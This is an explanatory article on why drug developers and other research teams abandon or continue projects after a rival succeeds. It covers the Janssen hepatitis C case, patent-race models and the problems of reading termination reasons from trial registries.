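# Project abandonment after a rival succeeds in drug development and other research races

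## Development races, drug trials and what counts as abandoning a project

In a development race, several firms or research teams compete on similar projects at the same time. When one succeeds, the others must decide whether to stop, slow down, change direction or carry on. Much of the evidence on that decision comes from the drug industry. A rival's success leaves a trailing developer (a firm or team still at work when a rival has reached a later milestone) with less to win, but it also provides new evidence that the goal is within reach.

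Janssen, the pharmaceutical business of Johnson & Johnson, faced the decision in the summer of 2017, midway through trials of JNJ-4178, a combination of three antiviral drugs for hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver. On 3 August the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Mavyret, a rival treatment from AbbVie. Mukherjee (2017), in *The FDA Just Approved the First Drug That Can Treat All Hepatitis*, called the approval bad news for competitors. According to the FDA, Mavyret was the first eight-week treatment for all six major strains of the virus in patients who had no cirrhosis and were new to treatment; twelve weeks or more had been standard. POZ's *FDA OKs AbbVie's Mavyret for All Hepatitis C Genotypes* (2017) lists Mavyret's ingredients as a protease inhibitor and an NS5A inhibitor, which block two proteins that the virus needs to multiply. JNJ-4178 contained the same two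 kinds of drug, plus a third.

On 11 September, Janssen (2017) announced that it would complete the trials already running and then stop developing the combination, "in light of the increasing availability of a number of highly effective therapies". It would shift its hepatitis research to hepatitis B, where it saw more unmet need.

The drug seemed to work. Achillion, which had supplied one of its three ingredients, published the trial results six weeks later. *98.9% SVR12 achieved following six weeks of therapy* (2017) reports that 181 of 183 patients treated for six weeks had no detectable virus twelve weeks after finishing, the usual test of a cure. The trial had no group of patients on a competing treatment, and it excluded one of the six strains and everyone with cirrhosis, so it could not show that JNJ-4178 was better than Mavyret. But the project had not failed technically. Stopping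 such a project because competition has made it unprofitable is called strategic termination.

It is harder to know whether Mavyret alone led to Janssen's decision. Janssen cited several therapies, and Gilead (2017) had announced a further approval on 18 July, for patients who needed a second course of treatment. Each cure also left one fewer patient to treat, and Cartwright (2017), in *Janssen Ends HCV Collaboration with Achillion Amid Crowded Market*, described the market as contracting as well as crowded.

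### From the laboratory to approval

*Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2026) describes the path a US drug follows. In preclinical work, a firm makes a molecule and tests it in the laboratory and in animals. Phase I is the first use in people, mainly to look for toxic effects. In Phase II, the firm gives the drug to patients who have the disease and gets its first real evidence of whether it works. Phase III tests the drug in a much larger group, usually against a placebo or the existing treatment. The firm then applies to the FDA, whose reviewers examine the trial results and the firm's ability to manufacture the drug before deciding whether to approve it.

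Most drugs drop out before approval. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each testing one drug for one disease. Of these, 47.3% moved from Phase I to Phase II, 28.0% from Phase II to Phase III, and 55.0% from Phase III to an application, and regulators approved 91.8% of applications. Multiplied together, these rates give a drug entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of approval, compared with 10.4% in a well-known 2014 estimate. Success rates have shown no sign of recovery since. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reported that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were level with 2024 and that development took as long as at any point in the past decade.

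"Success" in these figures means moving on to the next stage, so a drug that works but goes no further, such as JNJ-4178, would count as a Phase II failure. Chancellor names lack of market potential as a leading cause of discontinuation, so the 28% figure for Phase II combines drugs that disappointed in patients with drugs that their owners expected to be unprofitable. An attrition rate therefore does not isolate the effect of competition.

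### Why the best evidence comes from drugs

To study how firms react to each other's results, a researcher has to know which firms were in the race, how far each had got, and when each result became public. Drug developers leave this record because the law requires it. Aryal and colleagues explain that firms must register a clinical trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and that listed companies must promptly tell investors about anything material to their business. Commercial databases collect these announcements. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, started with one covering 64,067 drugs and followed 10,639 Phase II projects between 1997 and 2014.

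The other advantage is that a drug's market and its technology can vary separately. The market is the disease, and the technology is the drug's mechanism, meaning the biological target it acts on and what it does to that target, such as blocking or activating it. Two drugs with the same mechanism are, in effect, tests of one idea about how to treat a disease. Krieger found that firms working on a typical disease were trying more than ten mechanisms, and that 59% of mechanisms had been tried on more than one disease. Adalimumab (Humira), for example, blocks an inflammatory protein and treats rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis and Crohn's disease. Researchers can therefore compare same-market rivals, which treat the same disease, with same-technology rivals, which share a mechanism, and with rivals that are both. This would be much harder for smartphones, because each one combines many technologies.

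Krieger adds reasons related to timing. Trial results come as discrete surprises. The basic science behind a drug is usually years old by the time the drug reaches Phase II, so few other events affect all the competing projects in the same month. Patents also run down while a firm waits to see how others fare, which makes waiting expensive.

The record still has gaps. Firms have some discretion over what counts as material, and Aryal and colleagues note that they may delay bad news or bundle it with good. Krieger's database listed a target for only about 70% of the projects in the sample. Labelling projects by technology also takes judgement. Krieger calls Eli Lilly's Alzheimer's drug solanezumab a BACE inhibitor, which would mean it blocks an enzyme involved in making amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. But solanezumab is an antibody that binds to amyloid. Whether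 it shares a technology with BACE inhibitors depends on whether technology is defined by the exact target or by the broader theory that amyloid drives the disease.

### What counts as abandonment

Krieger and Chancellor both define a project as one drug aimed at one disease. About a third of the drugs that reach Phase II go into Phase II trials for more than one disease, so one drug can be part of several projects. Abandonment is a developer's decision to stop a project for good.

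Ending a trial is different from abandoning a project. Janssen abandoned JNJ-4178 but let its trials run to completion. In *Pfizer makes ‘business decision’ to end phase 2 trial of autoimmune drug*, Waldron (2026) reported that in October 2026 Pfizer had stopped a trial in an autoimmune blood disorder and would not say whether it was finished with the drug. Until Pfizer announces a decision, that project should be counted as neither abandoned nor active.

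Delay can look like abandonment for months. After the FDA rejected the biotechnology company Disc's drug for a rare light-sensitivity disease, an observer might have assumed the project was over. Alvarado (2026), in *Disc’s once-spurned rare disease drug to get a second chance at approval*, later reported that the drug had succeeded in a Phase III trial and that Disc planned to return to the regulator. Even after a regulator rejects a drug, the developer still has to decide whether to continue.

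When a firm sells or licenses a project, it leaves but the project continues under another owner. The project ends only if nobody takes it up. Achillion, for instance, might have continued with its own ingredient after Janssen ended their licence agreement. BioPharma Dive (2017) quoted Achillion's chief executive as disappointed, given a 100% cure rate in an earlier trial, but as saying the company would stay focused on a different group of drugs.

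Idle projects are the hardest to count. Many firms never announce that they have ended a project; they start no more trials but still list the drug as "in Phase II". Krieger calls these zombie projects. Counting only official discontinuations, developers stopped 37% of the projects whose fate the data could show. Including zombie projects raised that share to 51%, and raised the exit hazard, the chance that a project still running is stopped in the next quarter, from 1.2% to 4%. Krieger's main findings about rivals hardly changed, which is reassuring for comparisons between groups of projects, but estimates of how often firms quit depend heavily on whether zombie projects count as abandoned.

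Some researchers set a time limit instead. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* classes a drug as a "commercial failure" if its developer has done nothing further with it for two years or more. This limit will include some projects that are only paused. The label also implies a commercial motive, which requires evidence beyond the firm's inactivity.

A firm that drops its own drug for a disease and buys a competitor's drug for the same disease has abandoned a project, because its own molecule will never reach those patients. But the firm is still in the market, and the project it bought continues under a new owner. A researcher would record one exit when counting projects but none when counting companies in the market, so the unit has to be clear before anyone says that a rival's success "drove out" a competitor.

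In the other case, a firm drops a disease but keeps the molecule. pharmaphorum's *Novartis abandons Fabhalta trial in lupus nephritis* describes an example from October 2026. Fabhalta was already on the market for other conditions when it failed a Phase II study in lupus nephritis, a kidney disease. Novartis abandoned the lupus nephritis project but kept the drug. A firm that moves a molecule from one disease to another has likewise abandoned its project for the first disease. Counts of stopped projects will therefore overstate how often firms give up on molecules altogether.

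### How a rival's news changes the decision

A firm deciding whether to continue a project should consider its continuation value, which is what the firm can expect the project to be worth from now on, ignoring money already spent. This value depends on the chance of success, the size of the reward and the remaining cost. News about a rival can change both the chance of success and the reward.

The discouragement effect is the fall in a project's value because a rival's success leaves a smaller prize. Some patients will already be on the rival's drug, and prices may be lower. The newcomer may also have to beat a treatment that did not exist when the project began, so a drug can work as its makers hoped and still fall short. Waldron (2026) reported in *AbbVie abandons phase 2 solid tumor drug over 'limited benefit'* that AbbVie dropped a Phase II antibody for solid tumours in November 2026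 because it was unlikely to beat the current standard of care.

Feasibility learning is the rise or fall in a firm's confidence that its own project can work after seeing how a rival's fared. The size of this change depends on shared technical risk, the part of the risk of failure that rival projects have in common because they test the same idea. Gardner (2026), in *GSK shelves cough drug acquired in $2B deal*, reported that GSK had stopped developing camlipixant after mixed Phase III results, making it the third drug of its class to fail. Most drugs fail anyway, so three failures are only modest evidence that the class has a common flaw, but a fourth developer should still take them into account.

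Learning from success also has a limit, because a rival can show that a drug target works without showing that anyone else's molecule does. Pfizer (2016) gave up its cholesterol drug bococizumab, citing both its clinical results and a changing market. Two drugs of the same type were already on sale, and their approvals had shown that the approach worked. But bococizumab's effect on cholesterol had faded over time, according to Drug Store News' *Pfizer shuts down development of PCSK9 inhibitor*.

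The table sets out the direction in which each effect pushes a firm that is still developing its drug.

| Relation to the rival | Rival succeeds | Rival fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same market only | Smaller prize: towards stopping. Little to learn about feasibility. | Larger prize: towards continuing. Little to learn about feasibility. |
| Same technology only | Prize roughly unchanged. More confidence in the approach: towards continuing. | Prize roughly unchanged. Less confidence in the approach: towards stopping. |
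| Same market and same technology | Smaller prize: towards stopping. Much more confidence: towards continuing. | Larger prize: towards continuing. Much less confidence: towards stopping. |

The column on failure follows Krieger's framework, and the column on success extends it. Krieger models periods in which no rival fails, when a firm grows more confident in a shared technology but also expects more competition. An announced success should have the same effects more strongly. Krieger notes that successes are harder to study because firms may reveal good results over several announcements.

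The "roughly unchanged" entry in the middle row may not always hold. A company whose drug succeeds in one disease may well try it in another, where it would compete for the same patients as companies with which it had previously shared only a technology.

In the bottom row the two effects oppose each other, so the outcome depends on their relative size, which formal models can calculate from how crowded the market is and how much the firm already knows about its own drug. Janssen and AbbVie belonged in this row, since their combinations treated the same disease and overlapped in two mechanisms. But Janssen had little left to learn from Mavyret's approval, because it had already brought a protease inhibitor for hepatitis C to market and JNJ-4178 had cured every patient in an earlier trial. The approval did reduce what JNJ-4178 could earn. A firm with an untested molecule would have learned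 much more from the first approval of any drug against its target.

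## When a rival's success should discourage and when it should encourage

Suppose two firms are testing drugs with the same mechanism, and no drug of this class has yet worked in patients. Both firms think the class has a 0.5 chance of working. If it does work, each drug has a 0.6 chance of succeeding in its trial, since an individual molecule may still be toxic or too weak. If it doesn't, each drug still has a 0.05 chance of succeeding in its trial by luck. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare both effects of a rival's success.

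Before any results, each firm's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325. Then the rival's trial succeeds. The case in which the class works accounts for 0.3 of that 0.325, so by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) the firm should now put the probability that the class works at 0.3/0.325, or about 0.92. Its own chance of success rises to about 0.56. If the rival had failed, the probability that the class works would have dropped to about 0.30 and the firm's own chance to about 0.21.

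The firm has to weigh this gain against the smaller prize. Let s be the share of the original payoff that is left after the rival's success. Ignoring costs, the project was worth 0.325 times the original payoff and is now worth about 0.558 × s times as much as that payoff, so it has gained value only if s is more than 0.325/0.558, or about 58%. A remaining cost that the firm would pay in either case lowers both values equally, so it does not change the 58%.

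Costs do matter for the decision to stop. With an original payoff of 100 and 20 still to spend, the project had a continuation value of 12.5 before the news. If half the payoff survives, the continuation value falls to about 8. The rival's success has made the firm worse off, but the firm should still finish the project. It should stop only if less than about 36% of the payoff survives. A researcher who counted only abandoned projects would find no effect of the rival's success in this case.

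A rival's success can also make a project worth pursuing when it wasn't before. If the firm still had 40 to spend, it would have expected to lose 7.5 before the rival's success and should have kept the drug shelved. After that success, it should restart the project if at least 72% of the payoff remains.

The 58% depends heavily on how much the firms knew beforehand. The table varies only the initial probability that the class works.

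| Probability that the class works, before the news | Firm's own chance before | Firm's own chance after the rival succeeds | Share of payoff that must survive for the project to gain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.364 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.558 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.595 | 92% |

The first success in a doubtful class can therefore encourage a trailing developer even if it takes most of the market. Later successes provide much less information. In the middle row, a second rival's success would encourage the trailing developer only if it left that developer about 94% of its remaining payoff. Janssen was near the bottom row in 2017 because it had good trial results of its own.

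### Races in which everyone knows the goal is possible

Economists first studied the discouragement effect by itself. In the early models of patent races, firms already know that the invention is possible, so a competitor's progress shows them only that they are behind.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) asks how large a lead a firm needs to drive its competitor out. In its simplest model, any lead is enough. Two firms pursue one patent, and one starts slightly earlier. Each firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. A firm researching alone would expect a profit, but if both kept going until the discovery, both would expect a loss.

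The result comes from reasoning backwards. If both firms kept working, the leader would eventually have enough experience to break even despite the competition. The follower, with less experience, would still expect a loss at that point and would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the leader has no reason to quit earlier and the follower does not start. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. The follower drops out even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become the more likely winner.

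That changes once the follower can leapfrog the leader, moving from behind to ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In one, the work has two stages and luck affects when a firm completes the first, so the less experienced firm may finish that stage sooner. The more experienced firm may then quit, but it will stay if it has built up enough experience in the first stage.

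Delayed information can also let a follower catch up. In a model where firms see each other's progress one period late, a follower one step behind may make a costly double effort and draw level before the leader can respond. A follower two steps behind drops out, and raising the value of the patent does not change this. As the delay shrinks, even a one-step lead becomes decisive.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) similarly found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no competitor. But in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where progress is partly random, they found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort increases as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also found that the leader does more research and that both firms speed up if the follower catches up. In both 1987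 models, falling behind can slow a firm without making it quit.

Laboratory tests support only part of this. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), Kassab and Xie found that players made the most effort when they were tied. But in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, which tested the 1987 model, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Subjects persisted where the theory predicts that they would give way, although these experiments are weak evidence about companies with boards and investors.

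### When feasibility is in doubt

*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) added the missing effect, which is that a rival's progress can encourage a trailing developer. Firms in the model do not know the hazard rate, the rate at which a firm still working on a problem solves it. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, the trailing developer is further behind and less likely to win, but it also learns that the problem may be easier than it had feared. Choi summarises this reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?" Whether the trailing developer gains or loses overall depends on which effect is larger.

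Dosis and Muthoo's model in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (2019) can be used to calculate when a rival's success should discourage a firm and when it should encourage it. Two firms must each complete a research stage and then a development stage. The first to complete both receives a prize worth v, and the other receives nothing. A period of full effort costs c and completes a stage with probability p if the project is feasible, but never if it is infeasible. The two projects are either both feasible or both infeasible. Each firm sees everything the other does, and a firm that stops can restart at no cost.

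While both firms are in research, every failure makes both more pessimistic about whether the project is feasible. The first success proves to both that it is, and the trailing firm then has to decide whether catching up is worth the cost. The model is solved backwards from the last stage.

First, suppose that both firms have reached development. Each will win half the time, and each pays c per period until one of them finishes. The value of being in this position is

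½ × [v − 2c/(p(2 − p))].

With p = 0.2 and c = 1, this is half of v minus 5.6.

Now suppose that the trailing developer is still in research. To draw level, it must succeed in a period in which the leader fails, which happens with probability p(1 − p), or 0.16. It should continue if 0.16 times the value of being level is at least the cost of a period's work. Rearranging gives the smallest prize that will keep it in the race:

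v = 2c/(p(2 − p)) + 2c/(p(1 − p)).

The first part is 5.6 and the second is 12.5, so the threshold is about 18.1. The table compares a prize below the threshold with one above it.

| | Prize of 15 | Prize of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of drawing level | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Expected gain from one more period of research | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| Cost of that period | 1 | 1 |
| Trailing developer's decision | Quit | Stay |
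| Trailing developer's continuation value | 0 | 0.43 |
| Leader's continuation value | 10 | 11.5 |

A rival's success can make a firm quit or work harder, depending on the prize. Suppose the prize is 20, both firms are still in research, and each thinks the project has a 45% chance of being feasible. By Dosis and Muthoo's formula, each will work at only about 45% of full effort, partly because it hopes the other will pay to find out whether the project is feasible. If one then succeeds, the other will go to full effort, but with a prize of 15 it would quit.

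The leader has a lot at stake in whether the competitor stays. A prize of 20 is worth 15 to the leader after costs if the competitor leaves and 11.5 if it stays. By staying, the competitor lowers the leader's payoff by about 3.5 for an expected gain of 0.43. Dosis and Muthoo point out that a leader should announce an intermediate success quickly when the prize is below the threshold, because the news will drive the competitor out. Above the threshold, the leader would prefer to hide the success.

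A larger prize can even reduce research before anyone has succeeded. Winning the research stage is worth about 13.1 when the prize is just below the threshold of 18.1, because the competitor will then leave, but only about 10.0 when the prize is just above it and the competitor will stay. The firms will therefore give up on research sooner, when they think the project has less than a 50% chance of being feasible rather than less than 38%.

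Dosis and Muthoo also say that the threshold rises with p, the chance of success in each period, so a higher p would drive more trailing developers out. This is wrong for much of p's range. With c = 1, their formula gives a threshold that falls from 32.7 when p is 0.1 to 18.1 when p is 0.2, reaches a low of 10.6 when p is about 0.55, and then rises to 24.2 when p is 0.9. When p is low, raising it saves the trailing developer many periods of spending, but when p is very high, the leader will probably finish before anyone can catch up. So where success in any one period is unlikely, quicker progress should keep more trailing developers in the race.

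### Second prizes and the cost of restarting

In the Dosis and Muthoo model, the race ends when the leader finishes, so the trailing firm has no decision left to make. In drug markets, a second approved drug can still sell, so whether the trailing firm should continue depends on the size of the prize for finishing second. Once the firm knows that the project is feasible, it expects to spend c/p on each remaining stage, or 5 in the example. A firm still in research has two stages left, so it should continue if the second prize is worth more than 10. A firm already in development has one stage left, so the prize needs to be worth more than 5.

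Balmaceda (2025), in *Competition and Sequential Research and Development*, drops the winner-takes-all assumption, considers what the firm already sells, and concludes that competition can either deter or encourage a follower. The reward for innovating is the difference between the firm's profits with the new product and its profits without it. Competition lowers both, so its effect on the follower depends on whether the difference shrinks or grows. For example, if a rival's new drug mainly takes sales from a firm's older product, the firm may have more reason to finish a replacement.

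Re-entry matters because a rival's success can lead a firm to revive a project it had stopped. Fudenberg and colleagues, like Choi, assumed that a firm that stops is out for good. But Choi acknowledged, in a passage that Dosis and Muthoo quote, that a firm that had dropped out might return once the remaining firm made the intermediate discovery. Firms might also prefer to let others enter first and follow only if those firms did well.

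Dosis and Muthoo assume the opposite extreme, that a firm can return to the race for free. In their example with a prize of 20, the trailing developer's continuation value is only 0.43, less than half the cost of one period's research. If restarting cost more than 0.43, a firm that had paused would stay out, while an otherwise identical firm that had kept working would continue. A drug developer that restarts may have to hire a new team and recruit trial sites again, with less time left on the patent. Assuming free re-entry therefore probably overstates how many stopped projects a rival's success would revive.

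Dosis and Muthoo give an example from physics of a success drawing others in. In 1986, Bednorz and Müller announced that a ceramic material conducted electricity without resistance at 35 kelvin, which physicists had thought impossible. The next year, another group reported a material that did so at around 90 kelvin, and hundreds of scientists rushed into the field. This is good evidence of feasibility learning, but the first discovery had left much of the prize unclaimed because better materials remained to be found. The example is less informative about a race in which the first success takes most of the reward.

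### How much of the risk rivals share

In Dosis and Muthoo's model, firms learn as much as possible from each other because if one project is feasible, so is the other. But drugs in the same class share only part of their risk, as bococizumab's failure showed.

Even a small amount of separate risk can change the decision. In the earlier example with a prize of 20, another period's research costs 1 and has an expected gain of 1.16. If the trailing developer is unsure whether its own version is feasible, it must multiply that gain by the probability of feasibility, and it should stay only if the probability is at least 87%. Each further failure lowers the probability, so a developer that begins just above 87% may continue briefly and then quit. A larger prize would lower the threshold.

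### When firms can hide their progress

All of this assumes that the trailing developer finds out about the success. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, studies the case where neither firm sees the other's results, launch or exit. The second firm to launch still profits if the technology works, but neither firm can learn from the other, and each knows only that its rival may already be ahead. Fear of being beaten can then lead a firm to stop gathering evidence and launch before it is sure that the product will succeed.

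*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on the first stage of a project, which may be impossible to solve. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and claim a reward, but its competitor can then use the solution to start on the second stage. Or it can keep quiet and work on the second stage alone, at the risk that its competitor will also solve the first stage and share the reward. Either firm can secretly quit at any time, but it cannot return.

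Song and Zhao show that the only symmetric equilibrium (a stable outcome in which both firms follow the same strategy) has three phases. A firm that succeeds early discloses the solution, because its competitor still has plenty of time to solve the problem. A firm that succeeds later hides the solution, because its competitor is close to giving up and would stay if it learned of the success. A firm that has not succeeded by a certain time exits.

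In Song and Zhao's numerical example, a firm that pays research costs of 0.8 per unit of time discloses a success if it comes before time 0.103, hides it if it comes between 0.103 and 0.294, and exits at 0.294 if it has found nothing. Cutting the cost to 0.2 moves the two dates to 1.346 and 1.537. Firms then persist much longer, but the period before exit in which they would hide a success stays the same length. The journal version (2021) has the same three phases.

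A rival's success will not encourage a firm that is about to give up, because the rival will conceal it. The rival's silence discourages the firm by making it more doubtful that the problem has a solution, and it leaves open the possibility that the rival has already found one. In the high-cost example, the worry that the rival has already succeeded makes competing firms quit too soon. Together, two firms spend 0.588 units of time on the first stage before giving up, whereas a single firm would spend 0.693. With the lower cost, two firms together search slightly longer than one, 3.074 units compared with 2.996.

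Song and Zhao contrast their result with Choi's, and attribute to Choi the claim that an early success always benefits the competitor. That overstates Choi's position, since Choi describes a harmful effect as well as a helpful one. The two papers differ on whether the helpful effect ever reaches the competitor. Moscarini and Squintani identify a similar problem, in which firms conceal good news to avoid attracting competitors, so researchers with less favourable information give up early or never join.

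Secrecy matters more for preliminary results than for drug approvals, which are public. The firms Song and Zhao study also have an unusually strong reason to keep their results secret, because disclosure gives the competitor the solution itself, which a drug approval does not.

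## Finding out why a project was stopped

Agouron Pharmaceuticals shelved the cancer drug Thymitaq after studies showed that it was "clearly active" but not enough of an improvement on other treatments to justify the cost of development. *Drug repurposing*, a review of why developers give up on drugs, lists the case under problems with efficacy. It would be just as reasonable to call it a commercial decision or a response to competition.

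The recorded reason for a termination is what the company announced or a database editor entered, but the actual motive is harder to establish. A rival's success made the company stop only if the company would otherwise have continued, and a one-line announcement is not enough to show that.

### What databases and registries record

Researchers who follow whole projects mostly use commercial databases such as Cortellis, Adis, Pharmaprojects and BioMedTracker. According to Krieger, Cortellis staff assemble each drug's history from patent filings, press releases, financial reports, trial registries and submissions to the FDA. They record which companies were developing the drug, for which disease and at what stage, and date each step, including any announcement that development had stopped.

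Such databases are mostly limited to what companies have disclosed. *Computational integration and meta-analysis of abandoned cardio-(vascular/renal/metabolic) therapeutics discontinued during clinical trials* covers 92 drugs that companies dropped between 2011 and 2022, which the researchers identified mainly from quarterly and annual company reports. They found no stated reason for dropping 52 of them.

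Results also vary with the data source. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) compares two studies of drugs entering trials. One used Pharmaprojects and found that 81% failed between 1989 and 2002. The other used data from an industry benchmarking group and found that 89% failed between 1991 and 2000. The studies covered different companies, which may explain part of the gap.

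ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, records trials rather than projects. When a trial stops early, its sponsor marks it as withdrawn (it never enrolled anyone), suspended (it may resume) or terminated. Since February 2007, sponsors have also been able to give a reason in a field headed "Why Study Stopped?". *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* describes the field as optional free text, limited at the time to 160 characters. Some entries explain almost nothing. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* quotes one that reads, in full, "Protocol modification".

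A trial that runs to its planned end has no stopping reason, even if the company then drops the drug. Janssen let its hepatitis C trials finish, so a researcher who searched the registry for stopped trials would miss that project.

### The main counts of stated reasons

AstraZeneca's staff reviewed 142 of the company's own projects from 2005 to 2010, with better access than outsiders had. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the terminated projects were stopped because of safety problems. The review included preclinical work, where toxicity is a common reason to stop, so its results are not comparable with counts of Phase II failures.

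The reviewers could also look beyond the official reason for stopping a project. Krol (2014) reported in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* that in 40% of the projects closed for lack of efficacy, the teams said they had lacked clear data linking the drug's target to the disease, or a well-validated animal model. The trial result was the immediate reason for stopping, but these teams had gone ahead on weak evidence.

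Arrowsmith (2011), in *Phase II failures*, examined 108 failures across the industry and found stated reasons for 87. Harrison later did the same for 218 failures between Phase II and application and found reasons for 174, as summarised in *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes*. Other researchers have counted stopped trials. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* covers China, and *Drug development in psoriatic arthritis* uses a commercial database for one disease. The newest count, by Fezzi (2026) in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, uses registry records from October 2026.

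| Source | Cases | Label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrowsmith | 87 Phase II failures, 2008–2010 | Strategic | 29% |
| Harrison | 174 failures from Phase II to application, 2013–2015 | Strategic (15%) or commercial (6%) | 21% |
| *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* | 312 discontinued trials in China | Commercial or strategic | 26.9% |
| *Drug development in psoriatic arthritis* | About 45 terminated trials | Business decision | 42.2% |
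| Fezzi | 434 terminated Phase III cancer trials with posted results | Administrative, business or funding | 16.6% |

Fezzi's share of trials stopped for business reasons is probably too low. A program sorted the entries by keyword and checked for efficacy, safety and enrolment before business reasons. It would therefore class an entry citing both slow enrolment and a change of strategy as an enrolment problem. Another 136 trials, almost a third, had no stated reason or one that the program could not classify, and they were nearly twice as numerous as the trials with a business label.

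The largest analysis is by Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*. They trained a language model on hand-classified stoppage reasons, then applied it to 28,561 stopped trials. About 37% had stopped for lack of participants, 7.6% for negative results such as poor efficacy, and 3.4% for safety. An earlier count of 3,125 trials also found a clear negative outcome in only 10.8%.

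These low figures understate how often drugs fail for technical reasons, because a trial usually has to run to its end to show that a drug doesn't work, and the registry then lists it as completed. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite an estimate that poor efficacy or safety explains 79% of setbacks in clinical trials.

Registry totals also mix companies with universities. *Exploring scalable assessment methods* found that, of 367 terminated trials at German and Californian university hospitals, 48% had stopped because of slow enrolment and 4% for lack of funding. In *The global landscape of pediatric monoclonal antibody (mAb) clinical trials*, business decisions were the most common specific reason for stopping industry-funded trials, while other funders mostly cited enrolment and logistics. A study of competition between companies therefore needs to separate trials by sponsor.

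Filipova and colleagues combined 36 sets of figures from 17 publications covering 1963 to 2016. On average, 23.5% of failures had "non-biological" reasons, a category that includes undisclosed reasons as well as commercial ones. The share ranged from zero to 48%. Several of the researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives, so they have an interest in finding a large biological share, though the team registered its method in advance. In reply to a critic, they stressed that their figures describe reported reasons, not ultimate causes.

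### What a "strategic" decision can be

Some strategic decisions are probably responses to rivals. Of the 25 strategic failures Arrowsmith counted, 16 involved targets that other drugs had already shown to be useful. Arrowsmith suggests that some of these projects ended because the drug offered too little advantage over others further ahead. Of the 21 failures with no stated reason, 17 also involved such targets. The strategic share of all 108 failures is between 23% and 43%, depending on how many of those 21 were strategic.

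A company may say it stopped a project for strategic reasons even when it has doubts about the drug. If it hopes to sell or license the drug, it has a reason to blame its own priorities rather than the molecule. If it is developing similar drugs, it may not want investors to question those too. A rival's success can also give the company a less embarrassing reason for stopping a project that was already going badly.

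Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found indirect evidence of such doubts. They checked whether genetic studies linked each drug's target to the disease, since such a link makes the drug more likely to work. The odds of having this genetic support were 39% lower for trials stopped for negative results than for other trials. Support was also weaker for trials whose sponsors cited business reasons or slow enrolment, but not for those stopped by the COVID-19 pandemic, which had nothing to do with the drug. This suggests that some sponsors had lost confidence in the science without saying so. But the pattern holds only on average, and a company that moves its money to better-supported drugs may honestly call that a business decision.

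A rival's success can also be recorded as a different reason for stopping. *Exploring scalable assessment methods* counts "external evidence" as a scientific reason, and 23 of its 367 trials stopped for it. *Discontinuation and nonpublication analysis of chronic pain randomized controlled trials* classes positive results from other studies as an administrative reason, along with changes in company strategy. An approved rival may also make patients less willing to join a trial, and the sponsor could then truthfully report slow enrolment. When a sponsor gives several reasons, *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* always treats the one based on the trial's own data as primary, so a competitive motive mentioned alongside it is not counted.

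The true share of strategic terminations could therefore be higher or lower than the share labelled strategic. Asking sponsors directly does not help much either. In the chronic pain study, 53 of 112 discontinued trials had no reason listed in the registry. The researchers found email addresses for 27 of those 53 trials and received ten replies.

### Idle projects, late news and restarted trials

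Zombie projects, which a company never officially ends, distort data on when projects stop as well as how many do. The problem would be worse if large companies had more of them than small ones, but Krieger found little difference by company size or experience.

A company might also wait for a competitor's exit to cancel a project that had been idle for years. A researcher would then mistake an old decision for a prompt reaction to the competitor. Counting inactive projects as stopped, as Krieger did in a separate test, reduces this risk, but the researcher then has to choose the date each project stopped. The date of the last reported activity may be too early, since the company could still have been deciding. Waiting two years before classifying a project avoids some mistakes, but leaves the most recent projects unclassified.

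Even when a company announces its decision to stop a project, it may do so late. Suppose it decides to stop in March, a rival wins approval in April, and the company tells investors in May. The dates would wrongly suggest that the company stopped because of the approval. Registry dates can be later still. All 675 trials in Fezzi's test set had finished collecting their main data by mid-December 2025, but 11 did not show a final status until July 2026 or later.

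Counting stopped trials is also a poor way to identify abandoned drugs, because it includes some projects that survive and misses many that end. Of the 312 discontinued trials in China, 90 later restarted, most often after problems with the trial's protocol. Krieger reports that only a small fraction of announcements that a project has ended come after a trial was stopped early.

### When two rivals fail separately

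Accurate reasons and dates would not solve the common-cause problem. Suppose two companies start Phase II trials of drugs with the same mechanism at about the same time, and the mechanism turns out to have no effect on the disease. One trial fails in March and the other in June, and each company stops when its own trial fails. The second company would have stopped in June even if the first had never existed, but the sequence of events looks like a reaction to the first failure.

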